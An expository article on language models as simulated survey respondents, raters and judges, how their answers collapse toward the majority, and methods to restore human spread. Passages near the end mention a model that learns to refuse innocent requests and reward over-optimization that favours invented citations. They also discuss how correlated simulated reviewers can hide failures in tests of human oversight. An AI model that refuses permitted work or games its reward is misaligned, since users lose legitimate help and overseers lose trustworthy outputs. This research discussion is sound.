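These answers barely vary. On the betting task, the human variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the twins' is zero. On the vaccine question, which divides people almost evenly, the twins may be giving the most likely answer for each record, which a model could do even if it represented people accurately.

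The problem varies between models. Zhang and Ma tested whether models reproduced 16 classic effects from experiments that people from the panel had taken part in. Most models reproduced between five and seven, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Its overall accuracy was no higher than that of the best older models, so the improvement is specific to these effects.

A twin may also show a human bias only because its training text describes the experiment, so testing twins on famous experiments can make them look more human than they are. In the mega-study, people were more likely to stay on a green energy plan if it was the default, but a default made no difference to their decisions about organ donation. The default affected the twins' decisions about organ donation but not about green energy. Organ donation is the classic example in research on defaults, while the green energy design was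 new. Similarly, reminding people about accuracy did not reliably improve their choice of headlines to share, but it did improve the twins' choices, as earlier published research would predict. Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins draw on that research from their training text.

Rich personal data has not solved this problem either. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where choices ranged from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The twins with the richest data still chose the most profitable option too often. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and it made the models contribute too much to the group instead of too little. The fine-tuned models were therefore the best at the games by the usual measure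 of individual accuracy, even though they had lost nearly all of the variation between people.

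## Methods for restoring human spread

Adding random noise can raise the variance of a model's answers to the human level, so a method that restores only the variance hasn't achieved much. Suppose a model's answers have 40% of the human variance, about the same as the twins' answers in the Columbia mega-study. People's answers to question A are related to their answers to question B but not to question C, while the model relates A equally to both. Adding enough independent noise to every answer would correct the variance but not these relationships.

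| | People | Model | Model plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each answer | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Correlation between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correlation between A and C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with the person's own answer | – | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The noise doesn't change the covariance between answers, but it raises their variance from 0.4 to 1, so every correlation shrinks to 0.4 times its old value. The correlation between A and B, which was right, is now too weak, and the false one between A and C remains. The model also predicts individuals less well.

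Better methods need different kinds of human data, and not all of them produce usable individual respondents.

| Method | Human data needed | Population distribution? | Individual respondents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the distribution | None | Yes | No |
| Vary the prompt | None | Yes, but less accurate | Yes, but their answers depend partly on wording |
| Fine-tune on human answers | Thousands of answers | Yes | Typical group members rather than particular people |
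| Reward a match with a target distribution | Thousands of answers, or a target that the developer chooses | Yes | Typical group members rather than particular people |
| Reweight twins | Answer shares on other questions | Yes | No |
| Transfer a regression from twins to people | Each person's answers to other questions | No | Yes, as best guesses for real people |

### Asking for the distribution

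A tuned model can often describe how answers divide even when its repeated answers don't divide that way. In tests by Jang and colleagues, where the prompt stated the target distribution, GPT-4o's average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. The distance was 0.03 when it gave all the percentages in a single call, or a long list of example answers. Because the prompt already contained the target, this shows only that the model can repeat a distribution it can't sample from.

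Other prompts for single answers hardly helped. Warning the model about its bias left the distance at 0.52, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 0.43. Having the model follow a sampling algorithm gave 0.48, because the algorithm needs a random number and the model can't produce one. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. If the algorithm assigns answer A to every number up to 70, both 42 and 37 lead to A.

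Survey questions are a better test, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Pooled personas had missed the real results on 100 Pew questions by 0.46, using 100 calls per question. On the same questions, a single request for the distribution of public opinion, without personas, missed by 0.22. On 24 other Pew questions with two to four options, three open models had errors of 0.18 to 0.20 when describing the distribution and 0.25 to 0.36 when answering as personas.

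To test whether describing helps only where the model knows public opinion well, Jang and colleagues looked at the 25 questions on which GPT-4o's descriptions were worst. The descriptions still had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. Because this selection favoured the personas, the result is good evidence that describing is the better method for population estimates. However, a researcher with no survey results for a new population can't check how accurate a description is.

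Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models matched demographic groups best when they stated the distribution in words. Among the paper's baselines, predicting an even split for every question gave an error of 0.363, while putting all the probability on the true most common answer gave an error of 0.707. A model that collapses onto the majority answer can therefore do worse than one with no information about the group, even if it identifies that answer correctly every time.

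The distributions that models describe are still far from accurate. On the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.8 out of 100. Longer reasoning made little difference. Claude's score fell to 39.46 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, while o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. Larger models did better, but each further gain required multiplying the model's size.

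Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, applies the same idea to open-ended answers. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and software then draws one of the five according to those probabilities. A collapsed model tends to produce its most likely output, but even its most likely list can contain varied items. On Jang and colleagues' Pew questions, verbalized sampling did about as well as the request for percentages that they devised.

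Asking a model to state probabilities may add little when the aim is just to collect varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage with GPT-4o and 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A verbalized version of the same prompt reached 87.2% with GPT-4o and 93.8% with the Llama model.

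Software can draw any number of answers from a distribution that a model describes, but if it draws separately for each question, one simulated person's answers will be unrelated to each other. A researcher could instead request a separate distribution for each persona and draw from that. This would preserve the differences between personas that the model describes, but not any other links between one person's answers.

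### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need an answer from each respondent, for example because the respondents go on to talk to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues keep the persona but vary the rest of the prompt. Each call uses one of four option orders, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three positions for the persona, for 36 combinations. With 100 personas per question, this reduced the total variation distance from the Pew results by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, without extra calls.

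The method works by making each persona's answers less repetitive. It raised the entropy of a persona's answers to the same question across repeated calls by 0.417 nats. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words raised this entropy by 0.003 nats and did not reduce the error. A sampling temperature of 1.5 raised it by 0.069 nats and reduced the error by only 0.015.

When a model's answers are very concentrated, almost any added variation brings them closer to people's. Jang and colleagues therefore checked whether the added variation was just noise. Across 50 questions, the correlation between simulated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of simulated differences in the right direction rose from 64% to 76%. Independent noise would not be expected to produce these improvements. In two open models, the pooled answers also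 moved towards the distribution each model gave when asked to describe public opinion, and ended up closer to that distribution than to an even split.

The variation is still not a good model of a person's inconsistency. A persona that answers "agree" when that option comes first and "disagree" when it comes last has changed its answer because of the layout. People are also sensitive to option order, but the method does not adjust the persona's sensitivity to match theirs. The remaining error of 0.36 is also much larger than the 0.22 from asking for the distribution directly.

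### Fine-tuning on human answers

A developer with enough human answers can train a model to reproduce their spread. Skobelev and colleagues took four tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on three surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each training prompt described a demographic group, such as people of a given age band, sex, race, region and education in the 1990s, and asked one question. The label was one real group member's answer. The researchers trained added weights amounting to less than 1% of each model's total.

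They also fine-tuned the same models on accepted Python solutions to programming problems from CodeNet, a public collection. To score the similarity of two programs, they converted each to a tree of its parts and counted the insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other, relative to the size of both. The table shows the median collision ratio R, which is above 1 when a model varies too little.

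| | GSS, before | GSS, highest at any sample size | GSS, all data | Programs, before | Programs, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With more than about 3,000 answers, R stayed within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey. Smaller samples could make the spread less accurate. Qwen3.5-2B started with almost exactly the right spread on the GSS, but its R rose to 2.22 with little data.

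Three thousand answers across the 376 GSS questions is only about eight per question, too few to learn how people divide on each one. The models probably first learned a general tendency to spread their answers, then learned more specific patterns from more data. With all the data, up to 4.7 million answers for the GSS, the median TV between model and human answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, depending on the model and survey. One would expect this pattern from the bound linking collision error to cross-entropy.

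Those figures compare the models with all respondents, including the ones they trained on. Against respondents the team had kept out of both training and validation, the median R was still between 1.03 and 1.08. But the questions were the same ones used in training, so the surveys show only that a model can learn how groups divide on questions for which the researcher already has thousands of answers.

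The program results need more caution because R covers only valid Python, which made up 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's outputs before fine-tuning and 89.7% after. The study also didn't run the programs to check whether they solved the problems, so some of the variety could come from mistakes.

Fine-tuning is more useful if it carries over to new questions. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on a large collection of survey results. They measured error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the human distribution. Compared with the best alternative method, fine-tuning reduced this distance by 32% to 46% on new topics and by 39% to 42% on questions from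 a different family of surveys.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) tested fine-tuned models on countries and on questions missing from their training data, and the models did slightly worse on the new questions than on the new countries. One way to address this, described in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025), is to collect a small sample of real answers to the new question, fine-tune the model again on them, and then predict the remaining answers.

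Training on one kind of human data doesn't necessarily make a model a good general simulator. Centaur, the Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, while the ordinary tuned Llama scored 16.56. The comparison puts Centaur at a disadvantage because much of the benchmark consists of surveys, which differ a lot from laboratory experiments.

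### Rewarding the right distribution

Rewarding a model for matching each respondent's recorded answer pushes it towards always giving the most common answer. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a second reward that depends on how often the model has recently given each answer.

Suppose the model is answering as a Republican woman in her thirties. The software picks one of her groups at random, say Republicans. If 30% of real Republicans choose an option but only 10% of the model's Republican personas have been choosing it, choosing it earns a reward of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. An option that the model overuses earns a negative reward. On ordered scales, the reward also depends on the distance between options.

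Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions from two Pew surveys and tested it on new respondents and on a third survey with unseen questions. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the respondent's. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the model's and people's answers, and is 0 if the distributions are identical. The group correlation measures how closely the model's demographic groups match real groups in the way they differ from the overall distribution. These are the results on the unseen questions.

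| | Accuracy | Divergence | Group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same human distribution for everyone | 0.513 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Model before training | 0.515 | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuned to match distributions | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Reward for accuracy and distribution | 0.531 | 0.088 | 0.33 |

The first row gives every respondent the real overall distribution for the question, regardless of who they are, and uses no trained model. Its divergence is by far the lowest, even though it contains no differences between groups, so the noise problem also appears in real data. Fine-tuning to match distributions, with an objective adapted from Suh and colleagues, similarly reduced the divergence by about three quarters but lost most of the group differences that the model had captured before fine-tuning.

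The combined reward preserved those differences, but it reduced the divergence by only 15% compared with the accuracy reward alone. On questions from the training surveys, the reduction was 34%. The reward formula may explain the limited improvement. Suppose 70% of every group answers yes to a yes-or-no question, and let f be the model's share of yes answers. A yes answer earns an average of 0.7 for accuracy plus 0.7 − f for distribution, while a no answer earns 0.3 plus 0.3 − (1 − f). The two totals are equal at f = 0.9, so training should settle at a 90/10 split. If people split 75/25 or more unevenly, training should lead the model to always give the majority answer.

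That calculation assumes the equal weights that Ma and colleagues used. Reducing the weight on accuracy would bring the split closer to 70/30, but they have not yet tested other weights. They also tested only one model on one dataset. The reward covers one demographic attribute and one question at a time, so it does nothing to make one simulated person's answers consistent with each other.

Dierking and colleagues address a different problem: how to keep several viewpoints in an assistant while still training it on rewards. The developer chooses a target distribution q over viewpoints, and training adds a penalty for departing from it. In theory, the best model then gives viewpoint s with a probability proportional to

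p(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α, where α = β/(β + η).

Here p is the distribution that ordinary preference training would produce, β is the inverse strength of the usual penalty for diverging from the base model, and η is the inverse strength of the new penalty. Within each viewpoint, the relative odds of different answers are the same as under ordinary preference training alone.

In the earlier example, a reward difference of 0.1 turned a 60/40 split into 99.6/0.4 at β = 50. Adding the new penalty with a 60/40 target changes the result to 95/5 if η is also 50, and to 70/30 if η is 5. With η at 5, raising β to 1,000 only moves the split to 71/29. The penalty therefore limits how far a small difference in reward can suppress a viewpoint.

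The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language-model judge to identify the prompts where the viewpoints matter and a second to rate each answer on a scale from one viewpoint to the other. Training then compares the ratings with the target distribution. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the method increased the reward on one cultural value and brought the distribution of answers on another value closer to its target.

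To reduce the number of samples needed, the method pools ratings from all relevant prompts. A model could meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the questions and the other side on the rest, with no spread on any single question. Dierking and colleagues argue that the overall mix is what matters for an assistant. Matching the overall mix would not be enough for a simulated population, and the target would also have to come from human data rather than from the developer.

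Other rewards encourage variety without a human target. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to answer under several numbered roles and rewards each answer for being far in meaning from the closest answer given under another role, if its quality is high enough. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades after training and 18 before. This is useful for brainstorming, but nobody can tell whether 40 is too many without human answers to the same request.

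### Correcting twins with real answers to other questions

Researchers often have real answers from the people they want to simulate, but not to the question that interests them. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses those answers to correct digital twins without retraining the model. The method is based on the observation that a twin can answer badly even when the relationships between its answers to different questions are realistic.

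The researcher first fits a regression that predicts the twins' answers to the new question from their answers to the old ones, then applies the same weights to the real people's answers to the old questions. For example, if twins who like one space film also tend to like another, the regression captures that link, and the method uses each person's real rating of the first film to predict their rating of the second. The second step doesn't use the twins' own ratings, so a twin's errors about its person don't directly affect that person's prediction.

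Fan and colleagues tested this on 500 users of MovieLens, a film-rating website. They gave GPT-4.1-mini each user's ratings of up to 250 films and had it predict the ratings of 250 others. They then held out each of the 250 predicted films in turn and treated the real ratings of the other 249 as known.

| | Average correlation with the person's rating |
|---|---|
| Twin's own prediction | 0.349 |
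| Twin with the other real ratings added to its prompt | 0.406 |
| Corrected by ridge regression | 0.516 |

The second and third rows use the same human data, so the correction makes better use of it than the language model does. Ridge regression, which keeps the weights small, was the best of ten correction methods, though all ten beat both kinds of twin. Part of the gain may come from users who rate every film generously, since their real ratings show this without a twin.

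On the Twin-2K-500 survey, the best correction improved the correlation for all 13 ways of building the twins, by 11% to 417%. The largest improvement was for the worst twins, which came from a version of GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on 500 participants. Correction raised their correlation with the remaining people from 0.058 to 0.299, the highest of all 13. The model had evidently learned how questions relate to one another without learning to predict individuals. Even so, a correlation of 0.299 explains only about 9% of the variance.

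The regression produces usable predictions for particular people but doesn't restore the spread among them. It gives each person one best guess, and good guesses vary less than real answers do. It works best when many old questions each contribute a little. People answered each question only once, so a prediction that depends mainly on one old answer is affected by the randomness in that answer.

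A second version of SYN-DIGITS estimates population distributions and needs only the overall human results for the old questions. It weights the twins so that their combined answers match those results as closely as possible, then applies the same weights to their answers to the new question. It also adds imaginary respondents who each always choose one option, so that the estimate can include options that no twin chooses. When twins rated the film *Toy Story*, for example, two thirds gave it four stars and none gave it five, although a quarter of real users gave it five.

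Fan and colleagues tested this version on 489 Pew questions with five options and on 500 films. The table shows the average total variation distance (TV) from the human results.

| | Pew questions | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected twins | 0.331 | 0.384 |
| Reweighted twins only | 0.276 | 0.308 |
| Imaginary respondents only | 0.226 | 0.184 |
| Both | 0.170 | 0.176 |

Using the imaginary respondents alone means predicting nearly the same distribution for every question, without a language model. Even so, this was more accurate than using the twins alone, even after reweighting. Adding the twins to the imaginary respondents reduced the error only slightly for films, from 0.184 to 0.176, but more for the Pew questions, from 0.226 to 0.170.

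Some members of the corrected group choose the same option whatever the question, so the group is not a set of realistic people. Both versions require answers in a fixed format, and neither works if the twins' answers are unrelated to the people they represent. A researcher who can collect a few real answers to the new question can use other statistical methods to combine them with the simulated ones.

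## Simulated raters and judges in training and oversight

Models also stand in for the people who rate other models. In preference training, a simulated rater chooses between pairs of answers. In evaluation, a simulated judge compares a finished model's answers with a rival's, labels texts or checks outputs for harm. Some of the variation in human ratings is careless error, which a developer would be glad to remove, but some of it is information about what people want.

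### AlpacaFarm

An early study, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), showed that a simulated rater can agree with people as well as another person does and still give misleading results. Its simulator let researchers test methods of learning from human feedback without paying people. A thousand comparisons cost about $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from the simulator.

The simplest simulated rater was GPT-4 with a single prompt at temperature zero. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The paper also gives the 65% figure for a more varied pool of simulated raters, and one GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. However, the simplest rater failed to reproduce reward over-optimization, an important effect of training on human ratings.

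A reward model only estimates what raters want. Training a language model to score higher on it improves the answers at first, but past some point they get worse, because the highest-scoring answers are increasingly ones the reward model overrates. The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where software draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad but the reward model mistakenly ranks them above all the others. The chance of keeping a bad answer is 15% with 16 draws, 72% with 128 and nearly 100% with 1,024.

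Noisy ratings make such mistakes more likely. Suppose raters dislike invented citations, and in five of the training comparisons the deciding difference is that one response contains an invented citation. If every label is correct, all five favour the response without it. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, there is about a 10% chance that most of the five favour the response with it. A reward model fitted to those labels would then score invented citations higher.

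When Dubois and colleagues trained models on human ratings, people's opinion of the models rose and then fell as optimization continued. With ratings from the single GPT-4 prompt, measured quality kept rising, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the human version of the experiment, however, PPO beat the answers of an older OpenAI model 55% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024.

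The team then added variety by making 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models, using different prompt formats and examples. They told two of the raters to favour long or short answers. They also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. With both changes, over-optimization appeared. The table shows how often a single label differed from the majority of three other labels of the same kind.

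| Rater | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13 with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

An ablation tested the flipped labels and the 13 raters separately. Flipping labels from the single GPT-4 prompt was enough to produce over-optimization, but using the 13 raters without flips was not. Over-optimization was strongest when the two were combined. This suggests that rater inconsistency contributes more to over-optimization than disagreement between raters does.

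The ablation doesn't prove that inconsistency is the cause among real people. Dubois and colleagues chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced the effect. The flips were unrelated to the content of the answers, and the 13 simulated raters differed mainly in which model they used, not in values or experience.

The noisy simulator was good for comparing methods. Its ranking of 11 methods and models had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback, or 0.94 when only the team's own models were included. But it was bad for producing a model to release. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of the older OpenAI model.

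| Source of the ratings used in training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Randomly flipping raters' labels makes a preference harder to detect. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, flipping a quarter of the labels reduces its share to 55%. This halves the margin over an even split, so detecting it takes about four times as many comparisons. A steadier simulated rater is therefore better for improving a model, but a researcher who wants to predict the results of training on human ratings needs one with realistic noise.

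A rater whose labels vary little can still be consistently wrong. The majority of four labels from one of the best GPT-4 prompts differed from the majority of four human labels on 33% of comparisons. Part of that disagreement comes from random variation in the human majority, but taking more votes from the same model can't remove the rest.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

Developers often combine several models in the hope that their errors will cancel. How well this works depends on how often the judges make the same errors. Suppose each of k judges has an error with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their judgments contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by k², so its variance is

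(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent judges has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With 32 judges and a correlation of 0.4, this is 32/13.4, or 2.4. Adding judges can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2.5.

Several 2026 studies estimated the effective number for real panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open models, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three sets of language questions. The correlations in the last two rows are calculated from the published effective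 numbers.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.0–2.3 |

Treating the judges' votes as independent makes results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes. Based on the estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, those votes carry as much information as about 350 independent ones, so a correct confidence interval is about 70% wider than one that assumes independence. Using judges from different model families helps only partly, because their errors are still correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.34 between families, compared with 0.53 within them.

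In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous judgments were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. The panel also had no practical advantage over its best member, scoring 72.0% against 71.8% on one dataset and doing worse than the best member on the other two. However, a developer may not know in advance which member is best, and the *SynthAVE* panel did beat every individual judge.

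Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. When a question divides people, this method treats legitimate minority answers as errors, so Li and colleagues also measured how well a panel recovers the full distribution of human answers.

Let h be the shares of people who give each answer. Write one person's answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. For a randomly chosen person, the squared distance from h averages 1 − Σh², which is the chance that two people give different answers. Averaging m people divides this error by m. A panel whose shares have a squared error of E is therefore worth

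(1 − Σh²) / E

randomly chosen people, with both quantities averaged over all the questions. By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. A different panel of 32, which labelled online comments as toxic or not, was worth only 1.5. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the first three figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

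A panel can achieve such scores without capturing any disagreement among people. Suppose a question has two options, a share p of people choose the more popular one, and every judge in the panel chooses it too. The formula then gives p/(1 − p), which is 2.3 people for a 70/30 split.

Choosing panel members for variety helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and brought the panel's answers closer to the human distribution. The best replacements were weaker models that made different errors. The team chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

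### Predicting where raters will disagree

A single model could avoid the limits of a panel if it could predict how people's judgments will divide. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary tuned models with models built from the same base models but trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

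The reasoning-trained models did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on texts where a third to a half of the raters held the minority view. The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual share of raters who applied a label, averaged over the five datasets and all model sizes.

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuned model, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
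| Ordinary tuned model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step helped when the prompt had no examples, so reasoning itself was evidently not the problem. Ni and colleagues suspect the cause is training on problems with one correct answer. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. The reasoning model usually treated the written guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the ordinary model more often took raters' different backgrounds into account.

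None of these results is good in absolute terms. The minority share was always between a third and a half, so predicting 0.5 for every text would be off by at most 0.17. The test therefore mostly shows that models lean too far to one side on contested texts. On a random sample, where a model must also identify which texts are contested, the reasoning-trained models were not significantly better or worse at predicting how much raters would vary.

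As with survey questions, asking a model for a percentage predicted how opinions were divided much better than sampling its answers repeatedly. Sampling was better at predicting the majority's label, so a developer who checks only that label could choose the method that is worse at predicting disagreement. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels beat the best language models on most of the contested sets, with an average gap of about 0.16.

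Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found a similar weakness with 28 emotion labels. They had four models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The entropy of a model's labels correlated with the entropy of people's labels at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small model fine-tuned on the same collection of comments. Each comment had only three to five human labels, so the human entropy was a rough estimate and even a perfect model would score well below 1.

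The models did better on emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude and love, than on approval or sudden realization, which depend more on context. Adjusting the results with human labels reduced the gap between the two distributions by 12% to 14% for three of the models, but hardly at all for the fourth. The fine-tuned model remained much closer to people.

### Right answers and contested questions

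Disagreement between models can still show which texts need human attention. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three doctoral students. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, the chance that two randomly drawn model labels would differ was 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. The increase was nearly the same in the other seven studies.

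The models also agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the more reliable studies, alpha was 0.61 among the students and between 0.47 and 0.64 between the students and each model except the oldest. Crowdworkers did worse than the models. The comparison may slightly favour the models, because the team used GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, to help write the labelling instructions.

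These results suggest that judges may fail together partly because some questions have no clear answer, which would make their shared errors less worrying. But when Kohli divided the questions finely by how much people disagreed, differences in difficulty accounted for only 13% to 34% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges. Disagreement between models flags contested texts but doesn't show how people divide on them. A figure of 0.250 is roughly what a split of 11 models against two would give.

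Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the definitions for one study, agreement among the students (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed with the students more. Simulated raters don't need to reproduce disagreement that a better definition would remove.

Other differences are specific to each rater. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained their choices. A classifier identified the person from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, after the effect of the sentences was partly removed. It was right 96% of the time when given the average of 50 labels and explanations. Random label flips can't imitate these differences because they aren't tied to a particular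 person. Fine-tuning on one person's past labels and explanations imitated that person better than prompting did.

Whether a model can replace a rater therefore depends on the purpose of the ratings. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for cases where the aim is to find the judgment that raters share. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether disagreement rises. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on judgments of persuasiveness.

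Adding the model increased agreement in 49 of the 71 cases that passed the test with the standard prompt. Higher agreement is usually an improvement when a task has a right answer. On one image dataset with known correct labels, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, while all 36 less accurate ones failed.

On a contested question, the same increase in agreement can mean that the model has replaced a minority view with the majority's. In a simulation with two groups of raters who disagreed, a model that followed the larger group often passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest testing each group separately or, if the groups are unknown, using a stricter version of the test that also rejects a model for raising agreement too much.

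Preference ratings are a difficult case because they mix errors with real differences in taste. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where agreement among human raters (alpha) is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. When agreement is that low, there is little reason to treat the majority's choice as correct. A simulated rater that always gives the same answer would still turn a 60/40 split into a unanimous preference, which preference training then amplifies further.

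### Can narrowing make a model safer?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest that mode collapse may be desirable in a model that predicts people. They consider using such a model to produce work that human researchers would write, for example on AI safety, and worry mainly that it might instead predict the output of a dangerous AI. A model that spreads its probability too widely will sometimes produce text that no human would write, which could be a serious problem for this use.

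The argument depends on the difference between forward and reverse KL. When a model gives 1% probability to text that a person would almost never write, forward KL increases by only about 0.01 nats. Reverse KL increases by about 0.08 nats if the person would write that text one time in a million, and becomes infinite if the person would never write it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that RLHF acts like reverse KL if human approval measures how likely a person is to write something.

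That condition is doubtful, because preference training favours answers that raters like, and these may include answers that no person would have written. A model's behaviour can also narrow to something bad, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of a model that learns to avoid harm by refusing innocent requests. They also treat mode collapse as a hint that tuned models may differ from base models in other, more troubling ways.

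The argument is stronger for a model that imitates one careful expert than for one that represents a population. Removing text that no human would write makes both models safer, but removing all improbable text also removes rare human opinions.

### Testing human oversight with simulated judges

Oversight means that people check an AI system's work and decide whether to accept it. Researchers can test a checking procedure on simulated people before recruiting real ones, but if the simulated people vary too little, the procedure can look better or worse than it would with real people.

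Suppose one false argument convinces 30% of human reviewers and another convinces 60%. A simulated reviewer that always gives the most common human response will reject the first every time and accept the second every time. A test using this reviewer correctly identifies the second argument as more dangerous, but it reports failure rates of 0% and 100% instead of 30% and 60%, so it misses the problem with the first argument entirely.

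Errors that reviewers share distort tests of procedures that use more than one reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful outputs, and the procedure fails only if two reviewers miss the same output.

| Relation between the two reviewers | Harmful outputs that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.4 | 4.6% |
| Identical errors | 10% |

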